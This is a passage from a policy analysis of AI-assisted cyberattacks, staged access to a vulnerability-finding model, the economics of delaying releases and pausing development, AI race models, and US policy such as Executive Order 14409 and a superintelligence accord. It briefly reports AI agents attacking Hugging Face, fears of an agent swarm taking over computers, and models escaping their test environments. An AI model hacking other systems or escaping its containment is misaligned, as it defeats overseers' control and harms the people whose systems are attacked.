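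AI also lets one group attack many more targets. The 2025 espionage campaign went after about thirty organisations. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* describes a later case, reported by the security company CrowdStrike, in which a China-linked group used AI agents to support attacks on more than 200 organisations in 11 days.

The NCSC's yearly totals are little help in judging the trend, because the agency has almost certainly changed what it counts. ITPro reports 80 "nationally significant" attacks in the year to August 2026, about 60% fewer than the 204 reported for the previous year in Security On Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week*. But in April 2026 the NCSC's head said it was still handling four such incidents a week, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents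 a week* (2026). At that rate, the total since September would already have passed 130. The reporting year also ended on 31 August, just before the rise in AI-assisted attacks.

Investigators often cannot tell whether an attacker used AI. *AI Security 2026* (2026), by the security company Sophos, describes a case in which the company knew AI was used only because the attackers had left their development tools on a device it could examine. Sophos therefore thinks AI-assisted attacks are more common than any security company can prove.

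Patching still matters, even though many of the autumn attacks did not need an unpatched flaw. In Verizon's yearly study of breaches, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya cites, attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 31% of cases, up from 20% a year earlier. Sophos describes a flaw that attackers exploited within 24 hours of someone publishing a demonstration.

### How much the head start helped

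Early access led to repairs that probably would not have happened in 2026 without it. Nobody had noticed the OpenBSD flaw in 27 years, and anyone was unlikely to find it by chance that spring. Mozilla's 271 fixes protect everyone who updates Firefox.

It is much harder to estimate how many attacks these repairs prevented. A repair prevents an attack only if an attacker would have found the flaw and used it. VulnCheck knows of attacks on just two of the 442 published flaws that it traces to Anthropic, and Garrity takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But few flaws would be attacked if maintainers had fixed them before attackers learned of them, which was the purpose of early access. Nobody knows what percentage of the flaws attackers would otherwise have exploited. Assuming each of the 9,300 patches closed one flaw, early access protected people from attacks through 93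 flaws if the percentage was 1%, and through 930 if it was 10%.

The partners are also hard to compare with everyone else because they include some of the world's richest software companies, which would have repaired many flaws without Mythos Preview. Schneier denies that the model finds flaws better than others do. That is hard to reconcile with Mozilla's results, unless Mozilla searched much harder the second time. But Anthropic itself says that commercially available models can already find many vulnerabilities, so the partners would have found some of theirs anyway.

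If Anthropic had sold the model to everyone in April instead of staging access, more people would have searched for flaws. But the open-source figures suggest that most of the extra flaws they found would have been left waiting for repair, while an attacker can use a flaw without waiting for a maintainer. This is a good reason to think that staged access was safer, though the comparison is with a hypothetical release.

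Attacks have risen since September, but most of them would probably have happened with or without Glasswing. Free attack tools had also appeared that year, and cheap models were good enough to run them against exposed systems with weak passwords. A patch from Glasswing does not stop someone who has guessed the password. The rise therefore does not necessarily show that the defenders' head start had ended, even though open-weight models reached roughly the level of Mythos Preview at about the same time.

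## The cost of delaying a release and of slowing development

Defenders who had early access in 2026 found flaws much faster than anyone repaired them, so they could have used more time. Delaying the release of a finished model would provide it. The firm would lose sales, but its research need not slow, because its staff can keep using the model to build the next one. Slowing development would also give defenders more time, because the model would arrive later, but it would use up the firm's lead unless rivals slowed down too.

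Anthropic delayed a release and slowed development in 2026. In October its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had delayed the release of Mythos from February to June and had probably given up much of a lead of several months, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. In November Anthropic announced a six-week delay in development that postpones pretraining.

A firm loses sales every day it delays a release. The delay helps defence only while attackers cannot get the same capability elsewhere and defenders are still making repairs, so commercial speed and defensive advantage conflict only during that period.

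### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a firm finishes a model that is very good at finding software flaws and gives it to vetted defenders the same day. Open-weight models match it 120 days later, roughly the four-month lag that Epoch AI measured. Defenders repair half of the remaining vulnerable systems every 60 days. Attackers get the capability when the firm releases the model to everyone or open-weight models catch up, whichever happens first. The repair rate is invented.

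The share of systems still vulnerable halves every 60 days, so after t days it is (1/2)^(t/60). If the firm releases its model after 30 days, 71% of systems are still vulnerable, and if it waits 90 days, 35% are. At 120 days, when 25% are still vulnerable, attackers get the capability without the firm's model, so delaying the release any further makes no difference.

The table repeats the calculation for faster and slower repairs. The half-life is the time defenders take to repair half of what is still unrepaired. The last column gives the cost of the delay for a model that would add $10 billion a year to the firm's sales, or about $27 million a day.

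| Delay before release | Vulnerable, 30-day half-life | Vulnerable, 60-day half-life | Vulnerable, 180-day half-life | Sales lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | $0 |
| 30 days | 50% | 71% | 89% | $0.8 billion |
| 90 days | 13% | 35% | 71% | $2.5 billion |
| 120 days | 6% | 25% | 63% | $3.3 billion |

A government can compare these costs with the damage that a delay prevents. If the damage is proportional to the number of systems still vulnerable when attackers get the capability, and that number halves every 60 days, the first 30 days of delay prevent 29% of the damage. Those days cost $0.8 billion, so they are worth it if attacks would do more than $2.8 billion in damage with no systems repaired. The 30 days from day 90 to day 120 cost the same but prevent another 10%, so they are worth it only if that damage would exceed about $7.9 billion.

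With a 180-day half-life for vulnerable systems, even the first 30 days of delay prevent only 11% of the damage. Officials would do better to speed up repairs than to lengthen the delay, because open-weight models would arrive anyway. Cutting the half-life from 180 days to 60 reduces the share of systems still vulnerable on day 120 from 63% to 25%, without costing the firm another day of sales.

Real half-lives vary widely. Most people get browser updates automatically, but by November, as far as Anthropic knew, open-source maintainers had patched only 12% of the flaws it had reported to them. If the half-life had been 180 days and reports had arrived at a steady rate after May, they would have patched about a third. Even the slowest repair rate in the table is therefore too optimistic for this kind of software.

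### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation's most important omission is safeguards. It assumes that attackers get the full capability on the day of release, but an ordinary customer of Claude Opus 5.5 made no progress on the hacking exercises that vetted users could often complete. If safeguards worked perfectly, the firm could sell the model on the first day and attackers would still have to wait for open-weight models. The result would be the same 25% as after a 120-day delay, with no lost sales. Real safeguards sometimes fail, so a delay still helps, but less than the table suggests. A firm can also use the delay to improve the safeguards, and Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic is holding back some newer models from general release until its misuse filters improve.

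A competitor's release can also end the benefit of a delay. Suppose another American firm releases an equally capable model with equally weak safeguards on day 45, when 59% of systems are still vulnerable. If the first firm still waits until day 90, it gives up another $1.2 billion in sales without protecting anyone. A government that wants a delay to work has to persuade every firm close to that level of capability to wait.

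Repairs might speed up after a general release, once defenders without early access can buy the model. But postponing the release also delays distillation, so open-weight models may take longer to catch up.

The cost of delaying a release is also uncertain. Some customers will buy later, but others will sign a long contract with a competitor, and the firm then loses more than the sales it would have made during the delay. Lost sales overstate lost profit, because the firm would have had to pay for expensive computing to serve those customers.

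### Slowing development spends the lead

Now suppose the firm stops developing its next model for 90 days and its rival carries on. A 120-day lead shrinks to 30 days. The next dangerous capability reaches defenders 90 days later, but it reaches attackers on the same date. If defenders halve the vulnerable share every 60 days, they can now reduce it only to 71% before attackers catch up, instead of 25%.

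A state that pauses development alone loses defensive advantage as well as commercial speed. If security against hackers were the only concern, a state that is ahead should develop quickly, release slowly and fix vulnerabilities in between. The good reasons for a pause come from other risks, such as the model misbehaving or someone stealing it.

A pause shrinks the leader's lead by less if the rival depends on copying the leader's work. If the leader were 120 days ahead and paused for 90, its lead would fall to 30 days if the rival kept its pace, but only to 60 if the pause also delayed the rival by 30 days. If the rival could make no progress without copying, the lead would stay at 120 days. Nobody has a good estimate of how much Chinese firms depend on copying.

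Anthropic's six-week delay shows what a firm might want in return for waiting. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents the delay as one of several voluntary steps towards the laws Amodei would like to see. According to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic will use the time mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, because American firms are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is nearly a quarter of a six-month lead and about a third of a four-month one.

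The company may not lose the full six weeks. Smaller research projects have continued and will make up part of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The company has also fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its own systems and moved sensitive training onto isolated machines. Better security can preserve a lead. Suppose the lead is 120 days and theft would end it at once. Giving up 42 days to prevent theft leaves a certain lead of 78 days, which is longer than the expected lead without the delay if the chance of theft was above 35%. The threshold is lower if the same security work protects later models.

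Amodei also wants to delay the use of new models to build their successors. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable ones. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that he wants a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which regulators could extend, for models much more capable than their predecessors. Researchers could still use the model for safety and security work during the wait. The firm could in principle also sell it, so the rule would slow research without necessarily delaying sales, the reverse of an ordinary release delay.

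How far a delay sets a firm back depends on how often such models arrive. If a firm trained a much stronger model every 90 days and had to wait 90 days each time, its researchers would always be working with the previous one. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports an estimate by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI helps with the work. At double the speed, a six-week pause gives up as much progress as a twelve-week pause would have before.

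### Two models of a race

The calculation above treats the rival's speed as fixed, but in a race each side chooses how careful to be partly by looking at the other. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, analyses this problem with a mathematical model in which several teams try to build the first transformative AI.

Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is enmity, so at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

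If nobody knows how capable any team is, each of n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(ne), up to a maximum of 1, where e is the enmity between teams and μ is how much skill matters relative to cutting corners. With μ = 1 and full enmity (e = 1), two teams each choose 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If the two teams have an enmity of 0.5 instead, both choose full safety and the danger disappears. A larger μ also makes the race safer. When teams know their own capabilities and enmity is low, an extra team can slightly reduce the risk, because the best of many teams is likely to be more capable and can take more precautions without losing its lead.

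Surprisingly, disaster can become more likely when all teams can see each other's capability. The leader then chooses as much safety as it can without losing, which is its lead over the second team divided by e, so a team with a narrow lead takes little care. For two teams with μ = 1 and full enmity, the lead averages one third, and the average chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%.

A state can thus also give up some of its lead to be more cautious. The race model also casts some doubt on a remedy that OpenAI proposed on the day of Amodei's second essay. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the company complained of making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards, and said it would publish a technical measure of its models' progress. In the race model, publishing capabilities can make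 matters worse. Publishing evidence of safety practices, however, could help firms reach an agreement, which the model does not allow for. Kreps's hope that openness will calm rival states concerns wars that start through miscalculation, which the model also leaves out.

The model also has one winner and one finish line, while real firms release better models every few months. Safety also does not always slow a firm down. Amodei says that many people joined Anthropic because of its safety practices, and that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He says those companies become much more interested in the same practices after a few such conversations. His account flatters his own company, but if it is even partly true, the trade-off between safety and capability is less harsh than in the model.

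*Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, finds that a safety improvement can encourage states to go faster, and that the extra risk can outweigh the improvement. To illustrate, suppose that a careful programme has a 2% chance of disaster and a rushed one has a 20% chance, which is too high for either state to accept. Researchers then find a way to halve both risks. If both states will accept a 10% chance, they now rush, and the risk of disaster rises from 2% to 10%. Officials should consider this effect when someone cites better safeguards as a reason to launch earlier.

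### Whether to slow down together

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* points out that the signatories want the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but do not ask anyone to slow down yet. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as influencing when AI above a given level of capability is developed in a country or internationally. Pacing in this sense means delaying development, though many people who argue about it also discuss releases.

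In September, Amodei's first essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), went further by proposing that companies admit independent evaluators, that companies in democracies coordinate their standards and speed, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He says this would not mean halting training or technical progress. His critics dispute different premises of his argument.

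#### That extra time is useful

Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. He argues that current models are worth studying and give people more reason for concern. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, he worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet. He believes another year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger.

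OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, similarly wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue responsibly "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Some of the sceptics want to go much slower. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that Amodei never explains why he believes careful companies can build advanced AI safely. If Amodei is wrong, six weeks of better procedures won't help much.

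#### That nobody can slow down alone

The employees' letter says that every company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if they both cooperated than if they both defected.

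In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley argues that if a careful firm thinks AI has an 80% chance of turning out well in its own hands and 60% in a rival's, stopping while the rival continues makes a good outcome less likely. The reasoning is sound if the estimates are right, but a firm can easily overestimate how much safer it is than its rivals.

Firms have slowed down alone for short periods. OpenAI says its September pause came at a "real competitive cost", and Anthropic announced its six-week delay without waiting for a competitor to match it. The premise that firms cannot slow down alone is therefore too strong for delays of a few weeks, at least for firms near the front, though it is much more plausible for a year-long delay.

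#### That the lead is large enough

President Trump rejected the September proposal because he wants America to stay ahead of China, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (Chen, *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI*). *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) sides with Trump. Beijing has not welcomed the proposal either, and a state newspaper called it a "Cold War playbook".

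Amodei accepts that America must not fall behind, but says in the first essay that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice its lead or the companies' commercial advantage. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wants tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips, and protection against weight theft and unauthorised distillation. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks China is too far behind for pacing to threaten Western dominance.

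Amodei would like an extra year or two, but says American firms are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. A one-year slowdown would use up even the longest of those leads if China continued at its present speed. Chip controls might lengthen the lead, but probably not by a year in time to help. A slowdown that long therefore needs China's cooperation, while a six-week delay does not. Amodei's opponents have a strong case against a long pause by America alone, but they often use it against delays much shorter than the lead.

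In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A slightly better model does not by itself give a country military dominance, which also depends on factories, energy, alliances and much else. If falling behind for two months is harmless, a slowdown that sets a country back two months is much easier to justify. The argument is less reassuring about a large lead in AI that can speed up its own development.

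#### That others can check

Tech Trenches questions whether anyone outside Anthropic can verify the six-week delay, since outsiders never saw the original start date and the company alone decides when its security is good enough. In the blog's view, Anthropic did postpone something, because the company's October share prospectus already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. The 14-day wait is also hard to verify, because Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work.

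Amodei proposes putting independent evaluators inside the companies, with much the same access as employees. Anthropic has started and OpenAI has promised to, but thezvi reports that neither is giving evaluators everything it promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether an industry should be allowed to police itself, especially when the man proposing the rules runs the leading company. Amodei would reply that he wants the rules in law, with regulators who can block training or release. The AI Futures Project suggests that domestic regulation may be a good place to start, where a government can at least send inspectors into buildings.

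Checking another country is much harder. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI is a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are so similar that inspectors would have to look deep into a rival's economic and military secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military systems recognisable, for instance through distinct hardware. A state could then see what its rival is deploying, but not whether the rival had slowed its research. Inspectors could more easily count chips and monitor large training runs, but they would miss progress that comes from methods that need less computing power.

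### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubt that voluntary pauses by industry can change the race between states. They expect states to restrain each other by threatening sabotage. If a state rushes towards AI that could dominate everyone else, its rivals have reason to stop it, because that state might lose control of the AI or use it against them. Rivals could secretly disrupt its training runs or, at the extreme, bomb its data centres.

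Hendrycks and colleagues think the AI superpowers already deter each other through the threat of sabotaging each other's AI projects. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They believe it could be stable if states say clearly which actions would lead to which responses, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough of what happens inside them. The theory implies that a very long lead is dangerous for the state that holds it, because rivals may respond with sabotage. A cyberattack that stopped the leader's training for 90 days would cut a 120-day lead to 30 days, as a voluntary pause of the same length would, but without any of the safety work a pause would allow.

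In the same RAND volume as Vaynman and Volpe, James Fearon argues that advanced AI is unlikely to let a state destroy a rival's nuclear weapons in one strike, because the attacker could not test its plan realistically and the defender could use decoys or move its weapons unpredictably. If he is right, a country that wins the AI race still cannot safely invade a nuclear power, and its rivals have less reason to risk a war by sabotaging its AI development. Hendrycks and colleagues take the possibility of such a strike seriously because they think AI might find hidden submarines and mobile launchers.

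In his chapter, Karl Mueller explains how an attack could happen even if Fearon is right. A state may strike first because its leaders wrongly believe a rival is about to disarm it. Mueller also notes that victims may be unable to tell who carried out a covert attack, so a threat to retaliate is not very credible. This makes sabotage more tempting but not stabilising.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence also has a practical problem. A missile launch is unmistakable, but a state approaches AI dominance one training run at a time, and its rivals would need good intelligence to guess which run to attack. Yet when a firm moves its training onto isolated machines to prevent theft, it also makes it harder for rival states to see that nothing alarming is happening.

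## How United States policy serves both aims

Since July 2025 the American government has mostly helped its firms build and sell AI faster, and since June 2026 it has also asked them to let officials and chosen defenders use the most dangerous models first. It has not ordered any firm to pause development. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 to strengthen cybersecurity and "ensure the United States remains the global leader in AI innovation", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Most provisions of American policy clearly serve one aim or the other, and the two conflict mainly over how long officials may keep a finished model from the market.

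### The Action Plan of July 2025

Most of the AI Action Plan serves commercial speed. Besides its deregulation and export provisions, it directs agencies to speed up permits for data centres, chip factories and power plants, and to make federal land available for data centres. These facilities take years to build, so faster permits will do little for models launched in 2026 but will affect how much compute American firms have later in the decade.

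The plan also contains defensive measures. It calls for a centre where operators of critical infrastructure can share warnings about AI-related threats. Researchers with federal funding would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers who screen orders and customers, a measure also on Toner's list. CAISI, the government's testing body, would examine frontier models for hacking and weapons risks and also assess Chinese models.

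None of this requires firms to delay product launches, so the two aims hardly conflicted in 2025. The plan let developers decide whether to publish a model's weights. But after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, officials wanted a say in who got such models and when.

### How 90 days became 30

That spring, officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a possible order about testing models before release. An early draft would have made the tests compulsory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. By May the draft made the tests voluntary but gave the government access to each model for up to 90 days, and Trump had invited technology executives to a signing ceremony on 21 May.

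Trump cancelled it a few hours beforehand. Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026) relays a Semafor report that Elon Musk, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks had each called him overnight. They argued that even a voluntary 90-day window would slow American companies relative to Chinese ones. Trump gave much the same reason in public, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

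Security officials had wanted the 90 days and industry executives wanted about two weeks, so the 30 days in the final order look like a compromise. A source told Axios that Sacks, who had left his White House job in March, and the economic adviser Ryan Baasch secured the shorter window, the voluntary framework and a clause against licensing. That is one anonymous account, though it fits Sacks's public complaints about regulation. The companies were not united against the original version, which OpenAI's chief lobbyist had broadly supported.

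Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a different account the day after the signing. He told a Senate committee that the only change was to shorten the deadline for setting up a clearinghouse for software flaws from 90 days to 30, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026). That deadline may have changed too, but it is hard to believe nothing else did. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who had seen a draft, called the final order "watered-down".

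The government probably gave up little power by including the clause against licensing, because, as Prairie Public notes, general rules for AI would have to come from Congress anyway. The clause also limits only the order's section on frontier models. Officials keep their powers under other laws, and later that month they used export controls against two Anthropic models.

### How Executive Order 14409 works

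The process starts with a classified test of how well a model can hack. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA design the test and set a threshold. A developer can ask whether a model passes it, even during development, and the NSA's director decides after consulting other officials. A model that passes is a "covered frontier model".

State laws instead define a frontier model by the computation used to train it. California, New York and a bill passed in Illinois set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). A firm can calculate its own training computation, but it has to ask the government about a secret test. However, a test of ability can catch a model that became good at hacking through later training on an existing base, as GLM-5.3 did,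 even if the total computation was modest.

Once the NSA has designated a model, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Latham & Watkins point out that the partners get access after the government does, so the delay before public release could be longer than the 30 days often given in news reports.

Suppose a firm finishes a model on 1 September. Only agencies can use it until 1 October, when partners such as banks and browser makers also get access. The public may wait until November or later, because the order doesn't limit how long the partners' early access can last. If open-weight models catch up on 1 January, the partners will have had three months to fix flaws, instead of the four they would have had with access from 1 September. The agencies can make up for some of the lost month by searching for flaws themselves,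 as one expert quoted in Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation* recommends.

The developer and the government together choose the partners in order to protect critical infrastructure, but the order contains no criteria for the choice. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, fears that officials could use this power against companies they are in conflict with. Officials had already been in conflict with Anthropic. Tom's Hardware reports that the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk shortly before Mythos Preview came out. The label bars defence contractors from using Anthropic's technology, and the company sued.

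Other parts of the order concern fixing security flaws. The Treasury leads the clearinghouse, where companies and agencies can coordinate their searches to avoid duplicate work, check which flaws are real and decide what to fix first. CISA has to help operators such as "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities" get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Jam Kraprayoon, another expert in Rosen and O'Brien, points out that these operators also need someone to fit the tools into their daily work.

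### What the agencies delivered

The Congressional Research Service lists nine tasks in the order, eight of which have a deadline of 30 or 60 days. Some information is public about four of the nine.

| Task | Due | Publicly known result |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up cyber defence of civilian agencies | 2 July | In June, CISA set a three-day deadline for dealing with serious flaws |
| Form the clearinghouse | 2 July | The White House announced "Gold Eagle" on 14 July |
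| Devise the hacking test and threshold | 1 August | Officials keep the criteria secret |
| Design the voluntary framework | 1 August | An official said it was finished on time, but it is unpublished |

#### Gold Eagle

Gold Eagle collects reports of software flaws that people have found with AI, checks them and removes duplicates, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. It then informs software makers through a platform that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs and that CISA also uses for other flaws. The screening should save maintainers some time, now that several models find the same bugs.

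Glasswing's figures suggest that the longest wait comes afterwards, while someone writes a patch. A White House official promised that engineers from industry and government would "triage, prioritize and fix" flaws (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*). Gold Eagle will relieve this bottleneck if these engineers write many of the fixes. If they mostly forward reports, volunteer maintainers will receive fewer duplicates but still have the same backlog of flaws to fix.

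Outsiders cannot easily tell which is happening. The White House did not name the companies involved, although its cyber director said they included developers of open-source AI models, according to Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*. Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought that the government's promises were overblown but that the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

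Companies may also hesitate to take part. Latham & Watkins warns that the order does not settle whether a flaw a company reports could become public under freedom-of-information law, or whether officials could later use the report against the company.

#### The framework and the models

The White House arranged a meeting with companies to discuss the finished framework, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. It would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. An official said the White House would not publish something merely because it was unclassified, according to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, which summarises reporting by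 Axios. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News.

There appears to be no public list of models that the NSA has designated or agencies have reviewed under the order. Some government testing also happens outside the order. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had already agreed to let CAISI test their new models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar agreements in 2024, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*.

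Anthropic may be using part of the framework, because its joint vetting with the government for Specialized Access closely resembles the joint choice of partners in the order. The resemblance doesn't show whether any developer has given the government a model for the full 30 days.

#### The money

The order provides no new funding. The Congressional Research Service notes that it relies on money Congress had already approved, and that the Treasury's 2027 budget included no specific request for the clearinghouse. The order directs budget officials only to look for existing grants that could go to developers of AI tools for finding flaws. The only expense it assigns to a particular department is the cost of its own publication, which the Department of War must pay.

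For the moment, a small water utility can probably expect more help from OpenAI's $1 billion programme than from the order.

### Memorandum 11

On 5 June, three days after the order, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which directs that national-security staff be given the most advanced models. It brings AI firms more government business and also requires agencies to ensure that the systems they adopt are reliable and controllable.

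The memorandum also directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to help industry protect its data centres and AI technology. According to the Congressional Research Service, this could mean sharing information, testing systems together or providing technical support. This help serves both aims because it protects firms' products and the country's lead, and it does not have to delay any launch.

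The order and the memorandum give the NSA several jobs that are hard to reconcile. It decides which models count as dangerous and can examine them before anyone outside the developer's company. It is also supposed to help protect the developers, while its own staff are among those who should get the best models for national-security work. The order calls for limits on how officials may use a firm's model, but it does not require the NSA to report a flaw the model finds during those 30 days. It also does not mention the government's existing process for deciding whether to disclose flaws or keep them for spying.

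### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to check them in four layers:

1. Staff monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, and make sure they do not hack into other systems.
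2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that problems get fixed.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks the same things.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the promise about hacking followed incidents in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got out of their test environments. The accord may prevent more such incidents, but it gives hospitals and banks no extra time to prepare, because it includes no waiting period or early access for defenders. For the same reason, the companies should lose few sales unless an auditor finds something serious.

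Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories have no common auditor or testing method. A company could therefore choose a lenient auditor. The accord also creates no legal duties, although Trump called it morally binding.

The companies did not agree on dates until 3 December. Besides hiring auditors, they are to announce a process for internal controls by the end of the year and have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. In the White House wording that CNA reports, they only "aim" to have a board committee meet by that date.

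On 4 October, Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force that works with the companies on the accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Bessent and Vice President JD Vance (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). It will consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers and religious organisations (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

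Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises a similar organisation for stockbrokers. But American law requires most brokers to join that organisation, and the commission reviews its rules. Unless Congress passed a similar law for AI, a developer could presumably ignore the new body or leave it.

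The Justice Department announced a task force of its own on 5 November. It coordinates cases against foreign states, criminal groups and others who misuse AI. Order 14409 had already made such cases a priority for prosecutors. The task force also advises on laws that would promote AI "without burdensome regulation", according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

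### Should review be compulsory?

Warner told Bessent that a purely voluntary regime would put the banking system and national security at risk. The Congressional Research Service warns that a major developer could decline to take part. Even a willing developer might have a dangerous model that falls outside the criteria.

The experts in Rosen and O'Brien identify two kinds of model that could escape review. The test measures only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen might not be covered. Firms also use their strongest models internally before anyone else gets them, and never release some of them. The government's 30 days come before a planned release to partners, so a developer that plans no release has no obvious point at which to hand over the model.

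A voluntary review can also put firms that cooperate at a disadvantage, because a competitor that refuses can sell first. In practice, firms may find it hard to refuse. *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) shows that doubts about whether the framework was truly voluntary were widespread before it was finished. But informal pressure does not affect all firms equally, and a firm that gives in cannot know whether its competitors got the same request.

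Opponents of mandatory review reply that it would slow American firms. Industry representatives had argued that the 90-day window would delay new products, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. The head of the Business Software Alliance, which represents large developers, praised the final order's "voluntary and phased approach", as quoted in TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*. Bessent says the order "strikes a very good balance between innovation and safety".

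This reply gave the executives who telephoned Trump a reasonable case against the May draft, but it is a much weaker argument against making the final version compulsory. A 90-day review would use up three quarters of a four-month lead over Chinese models, and the partners' turn could use up the rest. A 30-day review would use up a quarter, and part of it would overlap with the developer's own safety tests. If every American developer had to wait, none would lose customers to an American competitor that skipped the review. Models that were poor at hacking would be exempt.

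Londoño's concern about abuse of power is a better objection, since a government with the legal power to delay a release could use it out of spite. Legislators could reduce that danger by publishing the criteria, setting a firm deadline and letting companies appeal to a court. The current framework is secret, so companies outside the process cannot tell whether officials treat everyone alike.

OpenAI wants Congress to require independent audits and to make CAISI test the most powerful models before release. The Decoder suspects that OpenAI is motivated by business interests as well as safety, because large companies can most easily afford such reviews and the rules might keep cheap Chinese models out of the American market. The proposal could still be a good one, though it would not stop a criminal from downloading a Chinese model that had not been tested in the United States.

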